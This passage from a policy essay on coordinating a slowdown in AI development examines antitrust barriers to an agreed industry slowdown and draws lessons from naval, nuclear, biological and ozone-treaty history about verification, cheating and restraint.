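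When developers compete for commercial gain, rivals can more easily undo a lead gained by cheating, because companies learn from one another's products and one that falls behind could often recover. The threat to resume racing may therefore be enough to deter cheating. That threat may not be enough between states if either believes that a few months could decide the contest permanently.

Locks built into the chips could shorten the delay. A chip that needed a new licence every few weeks would slow down, even in a hidden data centre, if inspectors refused to renew the licence. Engineers would first have to make the lock tamper-proof, which is still a major technical problem. The political problem is at least as serious, because whoever controlled the licences could cripple another country's AI industry in an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve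 any shutdown. But states would have little reason to accept the lock without a veto, which an accused state could use to block its own punishment.

### When competitors may agree

Antitrust law restricts companies but does not stop governments from making a treaty. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge many agreements among competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn others "per se", without examining their effects. This second group includes price fixing and agreements whose only purpose is to limit output, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could place a joint slowdown in it.

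A safety motive might not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence because it rested on the claim that competition itself was harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

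Four subscribers to AI services brought a class action on similar grounds in September 2026. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on the day their leaders endorsed Amodei's first essay. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they trace the coordination to a joint statement in July. But the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and public praise for an essay is weak evidence of one. Sinha points out that none of the endorsements named a rate of progress, and both Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten weeks. Even if the suit fails, it could make company lawyers cautious, because a defendant that loses a private antitrust case normally pays three times the damage.

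Much safety cooperation carries less risk. Holland & Knight and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* support roughly the following division:

| Form of cooperation | Probable position under US law |
|---|---|
| Sharing technical information about attacks, vulnerabilities and misuse | Lawful if companies leave out prices, costs and business plans |
| Joint safety research or testing, with each company setting its own schedule | Probably lawful under the rule of reason |
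| Admitting independent evaluators, with each company deciding alone how to respond | Probably lawful, as it needs no agreement among competitors |
| Common standards that determine when a model is ready for release | Uncertain, depending on how narrow they are and whether they shut out rivals |
| Agreed limits on training, capabilities or release dates | High risk, and possibly illegal per se |

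A company may also slow down on its own, and competitors may jointly ask Congress for a law that slows all of them. If Congress passed one, the companies would not need an agreement among themselves. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could reduce the antitrust risk of a joint pause by having an independent auditor notify them when a model fails a test, which would limit what competitors tell one another directly. But if every company had promised the auditor to stop whenever any company's model failed, a court might still find an agreement among the companies, with the auditor as go-between.

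Antitrust officials from both parties doubt that safety work needs an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more room for joint work than the debate suggests. They are probably right about threat-sharing and testing, but their reassurances do not clearly cover an agreed slowdown, which would limit development.

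Official antitrust guidance could settle some of the uncertain cases. The federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, and AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* found no replacement after public comments closed in May 2026. Companies can still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Most of the experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, and many favoured guidance or such letters. One expert mentioned a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. However, guidance only describes what federal agencies intend to do, so states and customers could still sue.

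Full protection would need an act of Congress. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees the rule of reason for joint research ventures and spares registered ones from triple damages, but it leaves out most agreements that restrict the members' other research. Amodei has asked for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, but permission to talk would not protect a limit that the companies agreed on in those talks. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

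An antitrust exemption for agreements on the pace of AI development would have to name the permitted limits, such as limits on the size of training runs or the use of AI to build its successors. It would also have to rule out private and state lawsuits as well as federal ones. To prevent abuse, it would have to bar companies from discussing prices, wages and customers. A public body would have to approve each limit because, as AI Central notes, a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when its competitors' models pass it. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports concern among lawmakers and smaller companies that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Giving smaller companies a right to challenge the limits and setting an expiry date for the exemption would partly address that concern.

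An American antitrust exemption would not apply in the EU, where competition law expressly bans agreements that limit technical development unless they meet strict conditions. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the EU's chief antitrust enforcer thinks competition reduces AI's risks. Developers that sell in the EU therefore could not count on a similar exemption there.

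## Naval and nuclear arms races

Since the 1920s governments have agreed several times to limit weapons they were racing to build. None of these agreements ended the competition, and most shifted it to something they did not cover.

### Battleships, then cruisers

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made all earlier ones obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany, which had been far behind, could now compete from a more equal start. In 1909 British ministers feared that German shipyards were secretly running ahead of their published programme, and Britain ordered eight of the new ships in a single year. German yards turned out to be slower than feared. When the two governments discussed a limit in 1912, Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, and Britain refused.

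The race slowed without an agreement, because Germany began to spend more of its money on its army. By August 1914 Britain had about 29 modern capital ships (battleships and the faster battlecruisers) and Germany about 17. Historians still dispute how much the naval race contributed to the First World War. It helped push Britain towards France and Russia, but Germany had largely conceded the race before the war began.

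After World War I, the United States, Britain and Japan started work on even larger ships. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) describes how the British Admiralty found that it could not afford to continue the race but could not risk stopping while others went on. According to Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), some in Japan feared that naval spending would bring ruin or revolt.

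The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, finished or under construction. He also named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a limit on his own fleet would also shrink the American one, which was the greater threat. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams, so Hughes knew how small a share Japan would accept.

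The text of the treaty, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these limits on total tonnage:

| Country | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The first three countries therefore had capital ships in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Once the treaty took effect, navies had six months to make their surplus ships unfit for battle and eighteen months to finish scrapping them.

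The agreement was possible partly because the cuts happened at the same time, so nobody had to disarm first. Battleships take years to build and are very hard to hide, so the treaty could work without inspectors. The three main naval powers also agreed not to fortify most of their Pacific islands any further. This made a smaller fleet easier for Japan to accept, because the United States would find it harder to attack from nearby bases. The clause exempted Hawaii and British possessions west of 110° east, so Britain could still build a base at Singapore.

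Competition moved to cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, and the major navies began building cruisers of the maximum size. The treaty also let each country convert two ships that it would otherwise have scrapped into large aircraft carriers. Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

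A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit cruisers. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history site, reports that the United States wanted a total limit of about 250,000 tons, while Britain wanted 70 cruisers to protect its trade. Under the American limit, 70 cruisers would have averaged less than 3,600 tons each. Both countries wanted a limit, but each proposed one that suited the ships it needed.

They settled the dispute in London in 1930 by limiting the United States to 18 heavy cruisers, Britain to 15 and Japan to 12. They also agreed not to lay down replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. In Japan, opponents accused the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, of overriding the navy, and a nationalist shot him that November. The Japanese government gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave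 the Washington treaty, which expired two years later. In 1937 Japan began building *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, almost twice the old limit.

After 1945, sceptics of nuclear disarmament cited the naval treaties as evidence that any limit needs strict enforcement. Some evidence supports this view, since several navies had built cruisers heavier than they admitted. But Hall (1982) traces the end of naval limitation to Anglo-American rivalry and then to the threats from Japan and Germany. Japan left the treaties openly, with two years' notice, so better inspection would not have kept it in. The limits on battleships still lasted for more than 14 years and saved Britain, the United States and Japan a great deal of money.

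### The Manhattan Project and the German programme

The American atomic bomb project began as a race against Germany. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared that he would get a bomb first. In early 1942, as the American effort expanded into what became the Manhattan Project, the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and handed the work to civilian researchers. That December, American scientists achieved a sustained chain reaction, which German scientists never managed to do.

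Historians disagree about why the German programme fell so far behind. Werner Heisenberg, its leading physicist, later hinted that he and his colleagues had been reluctant to give Hitler a bomb. Most historians put more weight on scarce resources, scientific mistakes and the hope of a short war. Wartime secrecy hid the programme's lack of progress from the Allies for more than two years. German scientists also misjudged their rivals. When ten of them, held prisoner in England, heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, several at first refused to believe it.

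In late 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Manhattan Project's Los Alamos laboratory, learned that Germany had given up trying to build an atomic bomb. He had joined the project only to deter Germany from using one, so he left on Christmas Eve, he recalls in *Rotblat Account*. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

Rotblat recalled that the reason others most often gave for staying was scientific curiosity. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral qualms. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat wrote this down about 40 years later, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost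 from the start.

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1941, when nobody outside Germany could check whether it was justified. But by the time the Allies learned that Germany was not close to building one, the Manhattan Project had other purposes. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered in May, and dropped two on Japan in August. Evidence that a rival is behind may therefore fail to stop a race if it arrives late.

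### Who would disarm first

In June 1946 a new United Nations commission heard two plans to prevent a nuclear arms race. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American one, and the diplomat Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet one five days later. Both would have left no country with atomic bombs, but they put the steps in nearly opposite orders:

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
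| First | An international authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's | All countries ban atomic weapons |
| Next | The authority takes control of dangerous plants, and punishments come into force | The United States destroys its bombs within three months |
| Last | The United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and shares its know-how | Committees work out inspections and sanctions |
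| Punishment | No country can veto it | Each country punishes violators under its own law, and the Security Council veto remains |

The American plan came from an earlier report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The report proposed spreading the authority's plants across many countries, so that no state would gain a large head start by seizing those on its territory if the system broke down. It left out enforcement to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union, according to a US government history on OSTI. Baruch added penalties that no veto could block. In his speech, he warned that a country that seized a plant could have a bomb within 12 months (Baruch, 1946, in *The Baruch Plan*).

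If the United States had destroyed its bombs first, the Soviet Union could have kept building its own in secret and become the only country with them. If the Soviet Union had opened its territory first, the United States could have learned where its uranium was and then abandoned the plan with its bombs intact. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a hidden American veto. They quote Henry Wallace, then US Secretary of Commerce, who complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium supplies, and that the plan made it show both immediately.

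Small matched steps might have reduced the danger to both sides, but they were hard to design. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs even in 1947 and did not want the Soviet Union to know how few. The Soviet Union had none to give up in exchange.

Much of the argument was about the veto, although Zaidi and Dafoe think it probably mattered little. The only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement would be the threat of war, whatever the voting rules. Inspection was more important, and the Soviet position on it was weak. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), reported that Gromyko left inspection to a committee. In a debate that July, he asked why countries that had agreed not to use atomic weapons would need to stockpile them, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*. The Dutch delegate answered with a history of broken agreements.

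The Soviet Union later changed its stated position. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes telegrams in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where he would have had a veto. In December the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

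Historians disagree about whether either side was sincere. Some think Baruch designed his plan as propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe think he may also have wanted to protect the United States if the plan failed, keep private companies in the nuclear industry, and appear as the plan's author. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. They admit that historians know less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, but the crash programme is strong evidence for their conclusion.

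Many Americans also saw little need to compromise because they expected to keep their nuclear monopoly for many years. Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium. But two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that another country could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

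Both countries had kept working on bombs throughout the talks, and they went on to compete over larger ones. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in 1955. Together they had more than 10,000 warheads by 1959. Britain, France and China tested their own bombs between 1952 and 1964.

### The missile gap

From 1957 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry a nuclear warhead from one country to the other in about half an hour. The Soviet Union had tested one that August and launched the first satellite in October. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists what American agencies had forecast in 1960:

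| Forecast of Soviet ICBMs | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |

The United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in the missile race. The Soviet Union deployed only four of its first ICBMs, all at one site north of Moscow, according to Weapons and Warfare. The US Air Force forecast for mid-1961 was therefore 50 times too high, and even the lowest forecast was more than 12 times too high.

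The differences among the forecasts fit the agencies' interests. The Air Force would receive most of the money for new American ICBMs, while the Army and Navy competed with it for funds. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, published by the CIA, Bird and Bird say that the services' budget concerns affected their estimates. Self-interest does not explain everything, since the CIA had no missile force to expand and was almost as wrong as the Air Force. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but came closer to the truth because they made different assumptions.

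The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the error. In 1959 he boasted that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted that production had begun. American analysts also needed photographs of every possible missile site to rule out the existence of more missiles than they had found. President Eisenhower stopped spy flights for 16 months, partly because the Soviet Union objected and partly because he hoped for arms control talks, and the pause prolonged the false alarm.

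Satellites ended the missile gap scare. The first fully successful reconnaissance satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. In 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing about his missile strength. By September an official U.S. estimate put the Soviet force at no more than 25 intercontinental missile launchers, according to CHISE's *Missile gap*. The Air Force's intelligence chief still thought the number was likely about 50, in a dissent printed in the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961).

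John F. Kennedy had used the supposed gap in his 1960 election campaign, and historians disagree about whether he knew it did not exist. Day notes in *Of myths and missiles* that satellites supplied definitive proof only in late 1961, so Kennedy may have been honestly unsure. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and blames the surge in Soviet missile and space flights. This is plausible, although the agency was judging its own work.

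The false missile gap helped cause a Soviet build-up. In October 1961 the United States announced that it was ahead, which made Khrushchev's bluff worthless. The next year he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. Historians still argue over whether he mainly wanted to defend Cuba or to make up for his lack of ICBMs. An estimate published by the U.S. State Department put Soviet ICBM launchers at 205 to 235 in mid-1964, still far below the 700 missiles that the Air Force had expected a year earlier.

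### Limits on what could be seen

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and made both governments more willing to negotiate. Fallout from nuclear tests had also alarmed the public, especially after scientists found radioactive strontium in milk. The two countries and Britain had discussed a complete test ban since 1958 but could not agree on how to check compliance. By early 1963 the United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered no more than three.

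The three countries gave up on a complete ban and, on 5 August 1963, signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Aditya Sinha writes in The New Indian Express that it banned only what others could see. This is nearly right, though seismographs could detect large underground explosions from abroad. They could not reliably distinguish small ones from earthquakes.

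After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union moved their nuclear testing underground. The US military had supported the treaty on condition that a vigorous programme of underground tests continue, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty did far more for public health than for disarmament. France and China refused to sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

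The satellites that had disproved the missile gap made the next agreements possible. In May 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a five-year freeze on the number of long-range missile launchers. The United States kept 1,054 ICBM launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600. Each side agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them, and neither had to admit foreign inspectors. By then the Soviet Union had caught up in ICBMs, so it could accept a freeze it would probably have refused ten years earlier.

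Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside each missile. The United States and the Soviet Union were both developing missiles with several warheads, each of which could hit a different target. The United States put three on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles. These 1,046 launchers could carry about 6,600 warheads without exceeding the launcher limit. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s with larger missiles that could carry even more warheads.

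Both governments had expected this. In 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying such missiles, with on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union opposed. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on making and deploying them, but not on testing them. The United States had already tested them and the Soviet Union had not, so this ban would have let the Soviet Union catch up. As in 1946, each side proposed terms that suited its own position. Henry Kissinger, who directed the American negotiations, later said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

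The second round of talks produced a partial solution in 1979. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type would count as having several. The other side could observe the tests, so it did not need to look inside each missile. The US Senate never ratified the agreement, but both countries broadly followed it until 1986.

The other agreement of 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted defences against missiles. It allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, and in 1974 they cut this to one site. If one side could stop most of the other's missiles, the other would build more missiles, or might fear that its rival could strike first and survive the retaliation. The treaty was easier to accept because the available defences were expensive and did not work well against many warheads.

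The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived a serious breach. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials insisted that the radar was for tracking spacecraft, then admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty and agreed to take it down. The United States kept to the treaty in the meantime, probably because one unfinished radar could not change the balance quickly. It withdrew in 2002 to build a wider defence, and Russia later developed new weapons to get past that defence.

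Historians and arms control experts disagree about what SALT achieved. Critics say it let both countries spend heavily on warheads while claiming to restrain themselves. *Cold War to Code War*, an article by the campaign group ControlAI, credits SALT with preparing the way for later treaties that reduced arsenals. Those treaties used its counting rules and its ban on interference with satellites. But real cuts, and the first inspections of missile sites, came only after Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy in the late 1980s. SALT probably made the cuts easier to agree on once both governments wanted them. Without it, the build-up might also have been larger, since each side would have had to guess how many launchers the other planned.

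### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union were competing, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. Moscow was especially worried about West Germany. This common interest led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear powers the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967.

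The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a bargain between the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states and its other members. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, with help from countries that already have the technology. The five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline and does not require inspections of their weapons. Agreement was possible partly because the most powerful countries gave up very little.

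At first, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors mainly checked material that governments had declared. In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while passing inspections, partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed the programme, the IAEA drew up a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples, but countries can choose whether to accept it. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

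In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than 60 years later, nine countries have them, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and then joined the treaty in 1991.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Many never wanted them, and others relied on American protection. The United States also pressed Taiwan and South Korea to stop weapons work in the 1970s. But a country that considers building a bomb has to worry about whether its neighbours will follow. Inspections give it some assurance that they have not started, so the treaty probably helped even where other motives mattered more.

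The countries that already had nuclear weapons kept competing. The world's stockpile grew for 16 years after the treaty took effect and peaked in 1986 at around 70,000 warheads. Some other countries learned to enrich uranium for power stations, which the treaty allows, and so came much closer to being able to build a bomb.

### Surviving the nuclear race

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. It is tempting to conclude that the race was safe, or that deterrence works. But 77 years without a nuclear war, counting from the first Soviet test, are compatible with a substantial risk:

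| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 5% | 2% |

The decades without a nuclear war are good evidence against a risk of 5% a year but much weaker evidence against 1%, because a world with a 1% risk would still have avoided nuclear war almost half the time. Someone who began by thinking 0.1% and 1% equally likely should still give 1% a one-in-three chance of being correct. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is 63%.

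The calculation assumes that the risk was the same every year, but a few crises probably accounted for much of it. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and one in two. If he was even roughly right, two or three more crises of that kind would have made a war more likely than not. His figure was a personal judgement, and he may have overestimated the danger, but historians have since learned of risks he did not know about. Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons, and a Soviet submarine that American ships were forcing to the surface carried a nuclear torpedo.

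If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it as evidence, so anyone who looks back will always find that their own world survived. This argument applies fully only to extinction. Most possible nuclear wars would have left survivors to record them, so the absence of such a war is some evidence of how likely one was.

The known near misses cannot settle whether nuclear safeguards worked, because nobody can say how often a different officer would have made a different choice. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. American systems produced serious false alarms in 1979 and 1980. Optimists argue that the safeguards worked because people caught the mistakes each time. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found that safety measures sometimes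 caused dangerous accidents and that military organisations were slow to learn from them.

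## Restraint in biology, chemicals and aviation

In 1974, biologists in many countries stopped a set of promising experiments because some of them thought the work might be dangerous. They did so even though flasks of bacteria are too small for a rival to count, unlike the battleships and missile silos whose size made the arms treaties easier to enforce.

### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 researchers could join DNA from different species and have bacteria copy the result, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. Many scientists protested, but all observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's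 *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The following February, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They decided, though not unanimously, to resume work under rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger. Some experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care, others needed sealed rooms or bacteria too weak to survive outside, and a few had to wait. The weakened bacteria made the rules easier to accept because most researchers could continue their work.

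In mid-1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on these principles. LeRoy Walters, who served on the committee that oversaw them, describes how they worked in his foreword to the memoir of the NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson. Federal agencies paid for most of this research, so a scientist who broke the rules risked losing grants. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without authorisation. The NIH penalised him through his existing grants and, for three years, made it harder for him to get new ones. Companies did not have to follow the guidelines, though Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted plans for review.

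The NIH relaxed the rules as laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers did not appear, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). By early 1979 Maxine Singer, one of Asilomar's organisers, was already worried that the NIH was moving too slowly. By about 1982 local institutions had taken over what little oversight remained. Walters thinks the episode delayed research by two or three years at most.

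Competition had begun to strain the rules well before then. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium. In 1977 a San Francisco laboratory racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. The next year a Harvard group had to take its work on human insulin to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech produced human insulin first, using a chemically built gene that put its work under lighter rules.

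Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* concludes that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Asilomar is good evidence for the claim about scientific rivals. Nobody was selling a product made with recombinant DNA when the moratorium began, the pause was short, and every competitor paused at once. The companies that later followed the guidelines voluntarily are only weak evidence against the claim about commercial rivals, because the rules were already loosening and placed little burden on them.

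The case is also relevant to the fear that strict rules drive an industry away. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT, but adopted local safety rules instead. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. His advisers considered such weapons slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also had reason to fear that its research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another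 of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that officially made vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

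Inspectors might have missed it too. The same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and staff can destroy a culture before visitors arrive. Members of the convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories.

Without inspections, each side could also keep believing that the other was cheating. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled assuming that the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old weapons sites in December 1991 and found no active programme. His account is convenient for him, but the suspicion was hard to disprove from Moscow.

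The Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention did little to change the military balance, because both countries relied on nuclear weapons. For the same reason, the United States could give up its biological weapons without assurance that the Soviet Union would do the same. The convention is therefore poor evidence that a state would give up a weapon it considered decisive.

### The Montreal Protocol

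Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but European governments rejected this approach. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban. DuPont, the largest producer, had good reason to resist a second ban that applied only in the United States.

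DuPont looked for CFC substitutes in the 1970s but gave up around 1980, because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were legal. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and pressure for regulation returned. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it supported international limits. CFCs had become barely profitable, whereas the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and would be harder for small companies to make. DuPont also expected Congress or regulators to impose stricter rules if there was no treaty. The company said it had only followed the science. The science did change, but Maxwell and Briscoe show that by then limits also served DuPont's commercial interests.

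The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. Six months later DuPont said it would stop making them altogether. The protocol also lets a two-thirds majority of members speed up the timetable for everyone, including those that voted against it. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, describes how members used this power to turn the 50% cut into a complete phase-out by 1996.

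DeSombre rejects the common explanation for this success, that substitutes were already available, and patent data support her. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, counted patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible substitutes and compared them with those on chemicals with similar uses but no connection to ozone. Before 1987, there were few patents or articles on the substitutes, and the number was not rising. After the protocol, patents on substitutes rose by 400% relative to the comparison group and articles by 500%. A second statistical method gave smaller increases, of about 135% and 180%.

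Patents on substitutes rose gradually after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Dugoua argues that they would have jumped if companies had been keeping finished substitutes secret until there was a treaty. Chemists had known the molecules for decades without knowing how toxic they were or how to make them work in existing equipment. The protocol therefore led companies to develop much of the technology that made it affordable, and it also started a new race between them. Falkner (2005) reports in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont spent more than $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, while competing with Britain's ICI to be first to sell a new refrigerant.

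Trade limits discouraged countries from staying out of the Montreal Protocol. The original text of UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect, and later to ban imports of products that contained them. Members could exempt a non-member that obeyed the same limits, so the bans penalized countries for continuing to use CFCs, not simply for refusing to sign.

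Suppose, for illustration, that a country saves 3 by keeping CFCs and would lose 10 if every other country stopped trading with it in these goods. If its loss is proportional to the members' share of the market, staying out of the treaty is worthwhile only while that share is below 30%. Each new member increases the loss for countries still outside. Without the trade limits, staying out would always save 3. Industrial countries used more than 80% of the world's CFCs, so the threat was strong from the start. Brack notes that negotiators later disagreed about whether the more important aim of the trade limits had been to attract members or to stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

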